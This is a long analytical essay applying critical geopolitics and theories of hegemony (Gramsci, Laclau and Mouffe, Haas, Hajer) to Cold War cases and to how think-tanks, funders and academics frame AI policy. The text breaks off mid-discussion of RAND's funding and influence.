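# How think-tanks and academics turn AI policy proposals into common sense: an account from critical geopolitics

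## Critical geopolitics and the experts it studies

Critical geopolitics is a school of political geography whose scholars study how politicians, experts and the media describe the world, and how those descriptions shape foreign policy. It took form in English-speaking universities in the late 1980s and the 1990s. One of its main claims is that foreign policy professionals, including academics and think-tanks (research institutes that write for people in government), interpret events for ministers. They define what kind of problem an event is, and so what sort of remedy would fit it. Critical geopolitics also holds that, over time, some of their descriptions and recommendations become hegemonic, a term from the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci for dominance by consent. When a policy becomes dominant enough, people treat it as common sense and forget that anyone ever had to argue for it.

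Critical geopolitics developed around the study of the Cold War. Governments that make policy on artificial intelligence (AI) also rely on think-tanks and academics, so it should be possible to test the claim there too. No published study seems to have done so under the name of critical geopolitics, and the evidence therefore has to come from related research, journalism and policy documents.

### Geography as a guide to strategy

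The Swedish political scientist Rudolf Kjellén coined the word "geopolitics" in 1899. According to *The Geopolitics Reader* (Ó Tuathail, Dalby and Routledge, 1998), he and other imperial thinkers used it to mean the study of how the physical earth affects politics. The American naval historian Alfred Mahan had already argued in 1890 that national greatness depended on sea power, and that a country's land mass and position by the sea helped determine how much sea power it could build. The German geographer Friedrich Ratzel thought of the state as an organism that had to grow or die. Scholars now call this tradition classical geopolitics, and its writers presented their conclusions as findings about nature. The strategist Nicholas Spykman wrote in 1938, "Geography does not argue. It simply is" (quoted in Muller, *Text, Discourse, Affect and Things*). Fifty years later another strategist, Colin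 Gray, was still calling geopolitical analysis impartial between political systems.

The critics accept that mountains and seas exist, but argue that people choose which of them matter, where one region stops and the next begins, and what to call the result, and that they make these choices with purposes in mind. Mahan, for example, was a naval officer who recommended a bigger navy. Ratzel's theory that states grow like organisms suited a growing Germany, and the Nazis later made *Lebensraum*, the living space that such a state supposedly needs, a goal of their foreign policy.

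The "Western hemisphere" is a less sinister case. In 1813 Thomas Jefferson wrote that America "has a hemisphere to itself", and a decade later, in the Monroe Doctrine, the United States warned European powers against extending their political system to it. But one can cut a globe in half anywhere, and the United States shares the northern hemisphere with Europe. Choosing the cut that puts an ocean between them makes a political separation look like a geographical fact.

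Gearóid Ó Tuathail, one of the founders of critical geopolitics, also publishes as Gerard Toal. In *Reflection on Criticisms of Critical Geopolitics*, Toal (2021) traces his part in the school to the early 1980s, when a dispute over nuclear missiles in Europe made war between the superpowers seem close and, in his view, their leaders offered only stale dogma. He places the school's key figures left of centre, with ties to anti-nuclear and environmental movements, which is relevant to how one reads their work on generals and conservative institutes. He says they never denied the importance of physical geography, but concedes that they did not affirm it often enough.

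### Discourse and the intellectuals of statecraft

Critical geopolitics takes the term "discourse" from the French philosopher Michel Foucault and uses it for the shared categories and assumptions behind speeches, which let people make sense of what they hear and judge what it would be sensible to say next. In "Geopolitics and Discourse", a 1992 article that the *Reader* reprints, Ó Tuathail and John Agnew compare a discourse to a grammar, whose rules people infer from the sentences they hear. A discourse likewise makes some statements easy to say and understand without forcing anyone to say them. Describing Egypt as Islamic, for example, brings to mind different expectations and policies than describing it as Western, even though nothing in Egypt has changed.

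Critical geopolitics also studies who gets a hearing. For Muller, the study of discourse goes beyond texts because it includes who can speak with authority and whose way of classifying the world is left out. Kearns (2008), in *Progressive Geopolitics*, adds the institutions through which ideas take effect, and complains that much of the school's work is still about texts. If generals and sympathetic experts get to define "security" in military terms, for example, a request for a new weapon is a security matter and a request for social spending is not, which gives the weapon an initial advantage in the budget. That advantage doesn't guarantee funding, because other experts may disagree, as Ó Tuathail and colleagues allow, and other interests may object to the cost.

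Ó Tuathail and Agnew use "intellectuals of statecraft" to mean the whole community of officials, leaders, advisers and foreign-policy experts who comment on statecraft, influence it or carry it out. The term covers even desk officers, along with staff of the RAND Corporation (a think-tank that works on defence), analysts attached to arms manufacturers, and former office-holders such as Henry Kissinger, who get space in newspapers because of their old posts. These people mostly accept the state and its institutions as they are and try to solve the state's problems. The *Reader* places them in a tradition going back to Machiavelli's advice to the prince.

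Schooling, social networks, personality and sponsorship all help determine who joins this community. The British geographer Halford Mackinder, who called part of the Russian land mass the "heartland", owed his career to the Royal Geographical Society, an all-male club where the empire's establishment met. Ó Tuathail and colleagues argue that powerful institutions generally sponsor intellectuals who already share their outlook, so published work reflects the worldview of bankers and defence contractors rather than that of peasants or social workers. They assert this more than they demonstrate it. They also had in mind American foreign-policy institutes, nearly all of which they considered the creations of powerful conservatives. Whether the rule applies to AI policy depends on who funds which experts in that field.

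### Formal, practical and popular geopolitics

Critical geopolitics sorts reasoning about world politics by who does it and where. Formal geopolitics is the reasoning that think-tanks, academics and other foreign-policy professionals set out as worked arguments. In *Geopolitics and foreign policy*, Dodds points to the range of research institutions that support such writers. In AI policy, a typical example would be a think-tank report arguing that advanced chips are the bottleneck for powerful AI and that a government could hold a rival back by restricting their sale.

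Practical geopolitics is the reasoning and action of people who conduct foreign policy, such as ministers, officials and diplomats. An example is the October 2022 export rule in which the US Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Popular geopolitics covers the ideas about world politics that people meet in news, film, fiction and everyday talk. *The Terminator* (1984), a film in which a military computer network tries to wipe out humanity, is an example.

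Formal and practical reasoning differ in style as well as in setting. Strategists who write for journals follow rules about definition and debate. Officials mostly reason from commonplace assumptions about places and from simple contrasts, such as civilised and backward, or free and totalitarian. Ó Tuathail and Agnew hold that most geopolitical reasoning is of this practical kind. They also suspect that the formal strategies of the Cold War rested on "flimsy foundations", namely preconceptions that practitioners already shared. On that view, strategists often organise what people in government already believe, which challenges the assumption that experts create common sense.

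Ideas pass between the three in every direction. An official who needs a case for restricting chips can take the argument, and sometimes the wording, from a report. Once the rule exists, think-tanks can evaluate it and suggest improvements, and they may stop asking whether chips were the right thing to control. Former officials bring their assumptions when they take jobs in research institutes.

The public also helps shape geopolitical ideas. Muller cites the geographer Joanne Sharp, who argued in 1993 that geopolitics does not simply "trickle down" from elite texts to popular ones. Elite writers draw on what the public already believes to gain authority and acceptance. When Ronald Reagan called Nicaragua's contra rebels the moral equivalents of the founding fathers, he relied on an audience that revered the founders. An expert who warns that people could lose control of AI can likewise count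 on readers who have seen it happen in films, though it is hard to say in advance whether this makes the warning more persuasive or makes it sound like science fiction. A newspaper that reports an export rule as another round in a contest between Washington and Beijing passes the officials' picture back to the public.

### Kennan and containment

Ó Tuathail and Agnew applied their ideas to two documents by George Kennan, the American diplomat associated with the Cold War policy of containing the Soviet Union. In February 1946, Kennan was in temporary charge of the US embassy in Moscow. According to Teaching American History's edition of *The Long Telegram*, Washington wanted to know why the Soviet government opposed the newly formed World Bank. Kennan's (1946) reply, *The Charge in the Soviet Union (Kennan) to the Secretary of State*, known as the Long Telegram, ran to more than 5,000 words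 in five parts. He wrote that he could not compress so intricate a matter into a brief message without dangerous over-simplification.

Kennan told Washington that Soviet power did not follow a fixed plan or take unnecessary risks. He described it as unresponsive to the "logic of reason" but "highly sensitive to logic of force", and said it usually withdrew when it met strong resistance. He was therefore confident that the United States could solve the problem without a general war.

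The following January James Forrestal, the navy secretary, asked Kennan for a paper on the same theme, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2004). It appeared that July in the quarterly *Foreign Affairs* under the signature "X". Kennan (1947), in *The Sources of Soviet Conduct*, explained Soviet behaviour as the product of ideology and circumstances, and gave his recommendation a name, "long-term, patient but firm and vigilant containment" of Russian expansion. The word "containment" does not occur in the telegram, as The National Interest's *Kennan's Containment Strategy* points out. Within eighteen months a diplomat's secret cable had led to a published doctrine by the same man, which shows how thin the line between practical and formal geopolitics can be.

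Ó Tuathail and Agnew identify the images Kennan used to portray the Soviet Union. He portrayed it as Oriental. The telegram describes an atmosphere of "Oriental secretiveness and conspiracy", and the article says that caution and deception come naturally to "the Russian or oriental mind". Readers brought up on colonial contrasts between West and East would have understood at once that the Soviet leaders could not be reasoned with. Kennan drew that conclusion himself when he wrote that there could be "no appeal to common mental approaches".

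The two authors also find a sexual threat in the texts, in which the United States is the male guardian of a vulnerable Western Europe. They cite Kennan's references to "instinctive desires", to Marxism as a fig leaf, and to a Russia that would remain "in a certain sense an impotent" nation. This is the hardest part of their argument to accept, and one could drop it without much loss to the rest.

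The image of a flood matters more. Soviet political action, Kennan wrote, was "a fluid stream" that would fill "every nook and cranny" open to it. If the threat behaves like water, blocking it in Western Europe shifts the pressure to the Middle East or Asia, so the barrier has to run along the whole Soviet border. A policy that began with worries about Western Europe then becomes nearly global without anyone having made a separate case for each place. Ó Tuathail and Agnew think the image helps explain why American officials instinctively read North Korea's invasion of the South as a Soviet move.

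Together, the descriptions rule out more or less every option except containment. Negotiation has little point if a government does not respond to reason, and war is unnecessary if that government retreats before force and is in no hurry. The remaining option is to stand firm and wait. The Cold War historian John Lewis Gaddis admired the telegram for this quality. In a passage quoted in The Nation's *Solving for X*, he likened it to a medical X-ray, which yielded clarity and then "by implication a course of treatment".

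Ó Tuathail and Agnew look at the same step from diagnosis to treatment and distrust it. Kennan had taken a huge and varied country, they object, and turned it into a single actor with a fixed character, so that the policy followed from an abstraction. President Truman did something similar to Greece in March 1947, when he presented a complicated civil war as a contest between two ways of life. Their general conclusion is that geopolitical reasoning works by suppressing geography. (They make little of the telegram's more careful lines, the ones about Soviet caution and the avoidance of war, and those lines also did some of the persuading.)

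Kennan's influence on his government is less clear than his fame suggests. Officials in Washington were already growing more anti-Soviet when his cable arrived, as The Nation notes. The Foreign Service Journal credits him with intellectual support for a firmness that was already developing, and finds that American policy kept drifting through 1946 regardless. *Mr X and Containment* locates the essence of his thesis in four papers he wrote in Moscow, the earliest from September 1944. He had therefore been making the case for about seventeen months before it found its audience, which suggests that his readers' readiness mattered at least as much as his prose.

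Kennan also didn't get quite the policy he wanted. Carpenter, in *Excerpt from "American Diplomacy"*, explains that Kennan meant political containment, through measures such as the Marshall Plan of aid to Western Europe, and was dismayed when readers took his article as a call for military containment. Kennan later accepted the blame and admitted that his writing "was at best ambiguous". His description of the Soviet Union had ruled out many policies, but it left open whether containment should rely on economic aid or military force.

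### Later revisions

Looking back after twenty-five years, Toal describes critical geopolitics as more an approach than a developed theory, and says it still lacks core concepts. Feminist geographers objected to its focus on great men, and asked about the clerks who keep security bureaucracies running and the peace activists who oppose them. Other critics wanted less attention to texts and more to practice, or to material things such as military bases and the climate. Toal welcomes much of this work. But he thinks many scholars study everyday life partly because ordinary people are easier to reach than elites, and that what happens at the national and global scale still matters a great deal.

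Critical geopolitics is an interpretive approach. Its scholars reconstruct the assumptions that made a text persuasive, and ask who framed an event and why. They do not forecast how many reports it takes to produce a law, or when one description will have replaced another. Critical geopolitics therefore "predicts" something about AI policy only in the sense that it leads us to expect it. For instance, it leads us to expect that when officials treat a policy as obvious, somebody once had to argue for the description behind it, and that some rival descriptions dropped out before anyone refuted them. Either expectation could turn out to be wrong when checked against the record.

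Merje Kuus, a geographer at the University of British Columbia, did get access to the professionals. *Geopolitical Expertise in European Institutions* (Kuus 2014) draws on 110 interviews with 73 of them, mostly in Brussels, between 2007 and 2013. She wanted to know how particular claims gradually come to count as expert there while others fail, and did not try to establish whether the professionals' beliefs were accurate.

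Informal contacts turned out to matter as much as formal procedure, as did erudition, a smooth manner and an ability to work with people from many countries. In an earlier article, Kuus (2011) had examined one contest of this sort, in which the states that joined the European Union from 2004 onwards tried to establish themselves inside its institutions as the ones who understood its eastern neighbours. Her interviewees spoke on condition of anonymity, so outsiders cannot check who said what. But an analyst who has only the finished text, as with Kennan's telegram, learns nothing about the conversations that decided whether anyone would listen to it. Overtly geopolitical argument had become more common in Brussels over the previous decade. Kuus concluded that this was partly because of events abroad and partly because officials were using the language of geopolitics to argue about what the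 European Union was for and how it should use its power.

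## What makes a policy hegemonic or common sense

Antonio Gramsci, the leader of the Italian Communist Party, developed his ideas about hegemony in prison after Mussolini's government arrested him in 1926. His notebooks contain about three thousand pages of essays and jottings that he never prepared for publication, so no single passage settles what he meant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Antonio Gramsci* traces his use of "hegemony" to two older ones. Russian Marxists had used the word to mean the working class's leadership of its allies, and nineteenth-century Italian writers had used it to mean gradually winning a population over to a new national state. Gramsci combined these meanings and called a class hegemonic when it rules mostly because other classes accept its leadership.

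Gramsci wanted to know why the kind of revolution that had worked in Russia was not working further west. He argued that western states were supported by schools, churches, newspapers and private associations, which produced consent even when the economy was in trouble. A ruling class wins this consent by giving up some of its immediate interests. It also keeps police and courts ready for when consent fails. Gramsci described this combination as "hegemony protected by the armour of coercion".

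Intellectuals do much to organise consent. In *The Intellectuals*, published posthumously in 1949, Gramsci calls them the dominant group's "deputies". He counted managers, technicians and civil servants among them. He put "spontaneous" in inverted commas when he described the consent they help to organise, because he thought this consent came from the prestige that a dominant group enjoys through its place in the economy. A think-tank analyst easily fits his description of an intellectual, although Gramsci would have wanted to know which class the analyst worked for.

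Gramsci used "common sense", a less approving term in Italian than in English, for the jumble of beliefs that people pick up from religion, folklore and half-remembered philosophy and hold without examining. In *The Study of Philosophy and of Historical Materialism* (1932), he adds that a group can profess a view of the world borrowed from another group while its actions imply a different one. He also thought common sense had a sound core, which he called good sense, and he wanted intellectuals to develop that core rather than sneer at the rest. Acaroglu (2022) argues in *Antonio Gramsci* that whoever establishes and maintains a widespread common sense disposes whole populations to act in a particular way, which is a key part of hegemony.

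In the study of policy, it helps to apply the terms "hegemonic" and "common sense" to framings, which are ways of describing a problem that select its causes, its victims and the remedies that seem to fit. A framing is hegemonic when even many of the people it does not favour take it as their starting point, and it is common sense when they accept it without argument because it seems obvious. The two usually go together, but a framing can be hegemonic without being common sense to a particular official, who may know all the objections to it and still work within it because nobody will listen to anything else.

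### Dominant meanings and what they exclude

In *Hegemony and Socialist Strategy* (1985), the political theorists Ernesto Laclau and Chantal Mouffe keep Gramsci's concept of hegemony but reject two of his assumptions: that a hegemonic force must always be based on an economic class, and that a society normally has only one hegemonic centre. They argue that political terms and demands have no fixed meaning of their own. People give them meaning by linking them to a few privileged terms, called nodal points, which temporarily fix the meaning of the others.

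In the United States, for example, Congress paid for motorways under the National Interstate and Defense Highways Act of 1956 and for student loans under the National Defense Education Act of 1958. Calling both "national defence" linked two policies that have no natural connection with each other or with the army, and made it awkward to vote against either.

Laclau and Mouffe call a relation hegemonic when something particular, such as one group's demand, comes to stand for the whole community. They add that hegemony requires an opponent. Managers who reorganise an office to make it more efficient have no opponent, so Laclau and Mouffe would not call this hegemony. Muller applies the idea to geopolitics, arguing that a dominant discourse needs a threatening Other to hold it together, but that this Other can also disrupt it. "National defence" could justify student loans only while people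 feared the Soviet Union, and anyone who stopped fearing it could ask what the loans had to do with defence. Laclau and Mouffe therefore describe a hegemonic position as "always reversible".

Their preface to the 2001 edition borrows the philosopher Edmund Husserl's idea that concepts become "sedimented" when people use them without seeing the decisions that first established them, and that a critic can "reactivate" them by bringing those decisions back into view. This is the most precise version of the claim that people forget anyone ever had to argue for a dominant policy.

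In *Laclau and Mouffe's Hegemonic Project*, Townshend finds a place for this approach in the study of ideologies but doubts that the project as a whole can achieve its ambitions. The theory has at least one obvious weakness as a guide to policy. It is hard to think of an event that would count against it, because one can call a framing hegemonic if it lasts and say it was always precarious if it collapses. The theory needs observable signs that a framing is dominant, and ways to tell dominance from things that resemble it.

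### What hegemony is not

A policy can have majority support without being hegemonic. Surveys have found for years that more than eight in ten Americans favour background checks on all gun sales, yet Congress has not required them, and a senator can vote against them without seeming eccentric. A policy can also be hegemonic when most voters have never heard of it, as long as the people who deal with it take it for granted.

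Agreement among scientists does not make a policy hegemonic either. Nearly all climate scientists accept that people are warming the planet, but the United States has joined the Paris climate agreement, left it, rejoined it and left again as the presidency has changed hands.

Hegemony draws attention to a problem, as agenda-setting does, but it also narrows the range of remedies. Agenda-setting alone may leave the remedy wide open. After the bank failures of 2008 put financial regulation at the top of the agenda in most rich countries, politicians there argued about whether to break up the banks, tax them or make them hold more capital.

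Lobbying can work without persuading the public of anything. American sugar growers have preserved limits on imported sugar for decades, at the expense of everyone who buys sugar. They need a few members of Congress to care a great deal about sugar and the rest not to care much, but they don't need the public to see the limits as natural.

A hegemonic arrangement can survive publicity because people who read about it see nothing wrong. Regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it supervises, usually depends on people not looking closely. Before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, some staff of the American agency that oversaw offshore drilling had accepted gifts from oil and gas companies. This caused a scandal, and the government broke up the agency.

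Lobbying, regulatory capture and hegemony overlap in practice. A company that lobbies for a rule may also pay for the research that makes the rule look obvious, and officials at a captured agency may believe what they say. But each leaves different evidence, so evidence of lobbying alone does not show that a policy is hegemonic.

### Epistemic communities and discourse coalitions

Political scientists outside critical geopolitics have their own explanations of how experts gain influence. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, which opens a journal issue on the subject, starts with governments' uncertainty about problems such as damage to the ozone layer, where officials can't tell what is happening or even what would be in their country's interest. A crisis makes officials aware of this uncertainty, and they turn to specialists.

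Haas calls these specialists an epistemic community if they share values, beliefs about causes, standards for judging evidence, and a policy aim. He uses whaling to distinguish them from lobbies. Whale scientists, whaling companies and environmental campaigners all tried to influence the rules, but he considers only the scientists an epistemic community. He says that such a community would withdraw from the debate if evidence undermined its beliefs about causes, and an interest group would not. Experts with careers to protect may not always meet this standard.

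In Haas's account, experts gain much of their power by narrowing the options that officials consider. Officials rarely compare every possible policy and tend to take the first that seems good enough, so whoever rules out options as unworkable has much influence over the decision. Haas quotes the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who called the definition of alternatives "the supreme instrument of power". Haas's argument here is close to Laclau and Mouffe's, though his vocabulary is different. Bliesemann de Guevara, Kaczmarska and colleagues (2025), in *Introduction*, similarly describe expertise as fixing meaning by turning uncertainty into risks that people can manage.

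Haas acknowledges that leaders sometimes consult experts to justify a policy they have already chosen, or to have someone to blame if it fails, although experts consulted for these reasons may still end up imposing their own views. He also accepts that expert networks have more influence over the form of a policy than over whether powerful states will go along with it.

The Dutch political scientist Maarten Hajer's account requires less agreement among actors than Haas's. *The Politics of Environmental Discourse* (1995), his study of acid rain in Britain and the Netherlands, describes discourse coalitions, whose members share a storyline without necessarily sharing beliefs or even knowing one another. A storyline is a short account that stands in for a complicated problem. One of Hajer's examples was that preventing pollution pays for itself. An engineer could take this as a case for better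 filters, a minister as a way to avoid choosing between jobs and forests, and a campaigner as an admission that industry had been wasteful. Such a coalition benefits from vagueness, unlike Haas's experts, who succeed by being precise.

A researcher can distinguish an epistemic community from a discourse coalition by asking a policy's supporters, separately, why they support it. Members of an epistemic community should give roughly the same reasons and accept the same evidence, while members of a discourse coalition will use the same phrases but give different reasons. New findings may dissolve an epistemic community but leave a discourse coalition intact, because its members never relied on the same findings.

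Hajer also proposed two signs that a discourse has become dominant. People have to use its terms to be taken seriously, and institutions have built it into their routines.

### Four tests

The four tests below are this report's own. They draw on Gramsci, on Laclau and Mouffe, and on Hajer's two signs, but none of these writers proposed them as a set. A framing has become common sense among the people who make policy to the extent that:

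1. officials state it in their documents without arguing for it;
2. opponents accept it and dispute only the details;
3. it survives a change of government;
4. officials and experts dismiss proposals that reject it, instead of answering them.

The first test follows from Gramsci's definition, because people do not argue for what seems obvious. It can mislead if one compares different kinds of document, since treaties and statutes rarely argue for their contents the way consultation papers do. It is fairer to compare documents of the same kind from different years. If early strategy papers spend pages establishing a threat and later ones open with it as a known fact, that suggests the threat has come to seem obvious.

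Laclau and Mouffe supply the reasoning behind the second. They write that a hegemonic formation also includes its opponents when those opponents accept its basic terms and define their opposition by them. Their example is the triumph of free-market economics in the 1990s, which they think was deep enough to change the identity of left-wing parties. Many social democrats began to call themselves centre-left and to treat political problems as technical ones. Laclau and Mouffe write as disappointed socialists, and a social democrat might reply that the parties had learned from experience.

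The third test distinguishes a framing that has become common sense from one party's programme. A policy can pass this test through inertia, because new ministers inherit contracts, treaties and staff, and may continue the policy because stopping it would be expensive. It therefore matters whether they also keep describing the problem in the same way.

The fourth test is for marginalised alternatives, positions that people keep out of serious consideration without answering them on their merits. It is the hardest to apply fairly, because some proposals deserve only a short reply and officials can't refute every letter they receive. It helps to check whether anyone has ever answered the proposal properly. If so, an official who later dismisses it is saving time; otherwise, the official is relying on the framing alone.

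A framing that passes some tests and fails others is usually influential but still contested. Gramsci wrote about the common sense of peasants and workers, whereas these tests examine that of officials, politicians and experts, which may be very different from the public's. The tests also show only whether a framing is dominant, not whether experts made it so.

### Two Cold War cases

In the late 1950s a group of American physicists, economists and strategists, many of them at Harvard, MIT and RAND, developed a new way of thinking about nuclear weapons. If each side fears that a surprise attack could destroy its missiles, each has a reason to fire first in a crisis. Both are safer if their missiles can survive an attack, because neither has to rush to fire. By the same logic, defending cities against missiles can be dangerous, because a country that expects to survive retaliation may be more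 willing to strike. Two enemies therefore share an interest in limiting certain weapons. The group called this arms control, to distinguish it from disarmament.

Emanuel Adler's *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992), published in the same journal issue as Haas's article, treats them as an epistemic community whose ideas reached the Kennedy administration and then, through meetings between scientists, a counterpart community in Moscow. When American officials made the case against missile defences at a summit in 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, replied that defence was moral and attack was not. But five years later the two countries signed a treaty limiting missile defences. Haas lists arms control among the cases in which experts framed an issue early and obtained the outcomes they preferred, to the exclusion of others.

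By 1976 many people in Washington thought this had gone badly wrong. In November, days after Jimmy Carter won the presidency, a group of former officials, academics, business leaders and trade unionists launched the Committee on the Present Danger. They argued that the Soviet Union was building up its forces to dominate the world, and that détente, the policy of relaxing tension with Moscow, had lulled Americans into ignoring it. They called their founding statement "Common Sense and the Common Danger".

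In *Creating the Second Cold War* (1990), the geographer Simon Dalby studied the Committee on the Present Danger. Muller explains that Dalby used the Committee's documents to trace how Americans came to tell a particular story about security and danger. Dalby found that the Committee combined several kinds of expertise, including the study of Soviet politics, nuclear strategy and classical geopolitics, and that each filled gaps in the others. For example, a count of missiles can't show what a government intends to do with them, but a theory that the Soviet system must expand offers an answer. The Committee's chairmen included a union leader and an electronics manufacturer, so it looks more like one of Hajer's discourse coalitions than one of Haas's epistemic communities.

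It was successful. Ronald Reagan was a member, and about thirty other members took posts in his administration after he won the 1980 election. Carter had already begun to raise military spending and, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, had asked the Senate to delay its vote on a new arms treaty.

The Committee's framing nevertheless does rather poorly on the tests. Officials kept arguing for it. From 1981 the Pentagon published *Soviet Military Power*, a series of illustrated booklets meant to persuade readers that the threat was real. Many of Reagan's opponents accepted that Soviet power was a serious problem and argued over particular missiles, so the framing partly passes the second test. But a large movement wanted both sides to freeze their arsenals, and in 1983 the House of Representatives passed a resolution in favour of a freeze. Reagan dismissed the movement by suggesting that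 foreign agents had encouraged it, but the House vote shows that the proposal was still under serious consideration. The third test cannot be applied properly, because the Soviet Union had ceased to exist by the time the Democrats regained the presidency. Reagan himself had moved away from this framing before then. In 1987 he signed a treaty that abolished a whole class of missiles, and the next year in Moscow he said that his phrase "evil empire" belonged to another era.

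Arms control does better, but the result depends on how one states the framing. Successive Democratic and Republican administrations accepted the broad version, that the two superpowers should negotiate limits on their weapons. Even Reagan, who had campaigned against the existing treaty, stayed within this framing. He opened new talks within a year of taking office and complained that the old ones had not reduced weapons enough. By the late 1960s, few people in government still listened to supporters of complete disarmament. The narrower version, that defences against missiles are dangerous, never became as well established. Reagan rejected it in 1983 when he proposed a shield against nuclear attack, and his critics had to argue the case again at length, with calculations. In 2002 the United States left the treaty that limited missile defences.

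No one could have used critical geopolitics in 1976 to predict which of these groups would win. Both had professors, former officials and good connections. Both described the Soviet Union in a way that made their own remedy look like the only sensible one, much as Kennan had. They even shared personnel. Paul Nitze helped negotiate the first arms agreements with Moscow, then helped found the Committee, and then negotiated for Reagan. American policy moved between the two positions largely because of the invasion of Afghanistan, an election, and later a Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted a deal. Explaining why one group won therefore requires factors from outside critical geopolitics, such as events, money or the interests of the people in power.

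### Whether a true belief can be hegemonic

Readers of Gramsci disagree about whether hegemony implies deception. Greaves (2008) describes hegemony as a manipulation of consciousness that blocks ideas the oppressed would need to free themselves. On this reading, calling a belief hegemonic implies that it is suspect. But Gramsci also wanted the working class to achieve hegemony, presumably without deceiving itself. In the 1932 notes, he says that creating a new culture means spreading "truths already discovered" until people can act on them, and he thought this mattered more than a new discovery that stayed with a few intellectuals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he did not think that truth was only a matter of shared agreement.

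The belief that chlorofluorocarbons damage the ozone layer is both true and hegemonic. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, argued that these gases, then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Manufacturers disputed this for years. Haas credits a community of atmospheric scientists with framing the problem for the governments that agreed in 1987 to cut production. Every member of the United Nations has since joined that agreement. The framing now passes all four tests. Officials mention the damage without proving it, governments of left and right have kept the controls, companies that dislike the controls argue about deadlines and substitutes, and a minister who proposed to bring the gases back would get very little discussion.

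False beliefs can also become common sense. Haas warns that well-meaning experts can do great harm, and points to the "cult of the offensive", the conviction in Europe before 1914 that an attacking army would have the advantage. General staffs built their war plans on it, but in the war that followed, machine guns and barbed wire favoured the defenders.

The tests measure how people hold a framing. Whether it is true is a separate question that needs evidence about, for example, ozone or machine guns. If a framing of AI is common sense in Washington or Brussels, that doesn't count against it, but it is worth knowing because people seldom recheck what they no longer argue about. The ozone case also includes judgements that chemistry can't settle, such as how much rich countries should pay to help poorer ones give up the gases. Once the whole policy seems obvious, it takes some effort to distinguish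 these judgements from the scientific findings.

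## How think-tanks and academics carry AI advice into government

Officials have to hear a framing from someone they are willing to believe before they can take it for granted. In AI policy, that is often an expert intermediary, a person or body that turns research or ideas into advice governments can use. Academics do some of this work, and think-tanks do much of the rest.

In *Think Tanks in America* (2012), the sociologist Thomas Medvetz places think-tanks between universities, politics, business and the media, and argues that they borrow standing from all four. Their staff need enough academic credentials to pass as scholars and enough political sense to know what politicians can use right away. They also have to raise money and get quoted in the press. Too much of any one quality is a liability. An institute that behaves like a university publishes too late to influence policy, and one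 that simply repeats its donors' wishes looks like a lobbying firm. Medvetz thought American think-tanks had become very good at balancing these demands, and that scholars who kept their distance from politics and money had lost influence as a result.

His account explains why officials listen to think-tanks in general. Which descriptions of AI officials hear most often depends on how intermediaries define the problem, whose authority backs them, whom they place in government, and who funds them.

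### Defining the problem

In the autumn of 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic majority leader of the US Senate, held a series of closed meetings on AI with executives, researchers and campaigners. Hendrix (2024) reports in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* that at one meeting he asked each guest for their p(doom), slang for the probability that AI ends in catastrophe. Even a guest who considered the number meaningless had to deal with the question. For Maarten Hajer, one sign that a discourse is dominant is that people have to use its terms to be taken seriously. One question at one meeting is weak evidence of dominance, but it does show that slang from web forums had reached a meeting run by the Senate's majority leader.

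Refusing the terms puts critics at a disadvantage. Hendrix asked a panel of critics what vision of the future could displace Silicon Valley's. Jenna Burrell, a social scientist who studies technology, answered that they did not want to debate one grand vision against another. She wanted engineers to apply AI to particular problems, such as diagnosing disease, where people can understand and control what it does. This position is coherent, but it offers politicians little to use in a speech. Émile Torres, a philosopher on the panel who fiercely criticizes the AI safety movement, conceded that there may be some truth in the complaint that the left lacks an equally compelling vision.

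The name of a field can also define a problem. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, point out that the field's own researchers and organisations tend to use "AI safety" to mean work on catastrophic risks from future systems, although the words could describe any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They regret this narrower usage and would rather judge all work on AI's harms by its merits, which would put research on bias and privacy on the same footing as research on losing control of AI. If a government sets up an AI safety institute and hires people who call themselves AI safety researchers, the narrower usage may determine what the institute tests for without any minister deciding it.

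Funders define problems when they say what they will pay for. Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until late 2025, mainly distributes the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. It is closely aligned with effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. In its call for research on AI governance, Coefficient Giving says rapid progress in AI could plausibly lead to extreme risks, including human extinction, though it acknowledges that scientists still debate their nature and extent. It asked for proposals in six subject areas. These included legal liability for AI and threat modelling, according to Granted AI, a website that lists grants. A researcher studying how landlords use software to reject tenants would have to stretch the project to fit, or apply elsewhere.

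The AI Now Institute, a New York research group that studies AI's effects on society, starts from a different problem. Its paper *A Roadmap for Action* calls the dispute over AI "a fight about power, not progress". It criticizes people who predict doom or utopia for treating the public as passive witnesses to something inevitable. If the problem is that a few companies have too much power, testing their models for dangerous abilities does not help much, and may make the companies look responsible.

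Opponents of regulation see the rules themselves as the main danger. Nathan Leamer runs Build American AI, an advocacy group with backing from the AI industry. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes him telling the *New York Post* that the main consequence of "AI doomerism" is America falling behind in the global AI race. Free-market institutes develop this case further. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute has long argued that governments should let people try new technologies first and deal with harms as they appear, mostly under existing law. On that view, licensing advanced models harms society by preventing some products from being built.

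These definitions could coexist in principle, but the people who hold them disagree about whether politicians can attend to more than one. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who helped write the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, thinks they can't. He told Politico, for its October 2023 investigation *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, that Congress might give technology one burst of attention and then move on. A RAND Corporation spokesman replied that analysts can and should discuss catastrophic risks alongside other effects. If Venkatasubramanian is right, whoever defines the problem first has a large advantage.

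### Lending authority

RAND, which has advised the Pentagon since the 1940s, has all four assets that Medvetz describes. It employs people with doctorates and runs its own graduate school. Jason Matheny, its chief executive in 2023, had come from the Biden White House, where he oversaw policy on technology and national security. He argued before a House committee and in the *Washington Post* that advanced AI should be licensed. RAND also had money, including $15.5 million that Open Philanthropy granted in April and May 2023 for Matheny to spend at his discretion on AI and biosecurity work.

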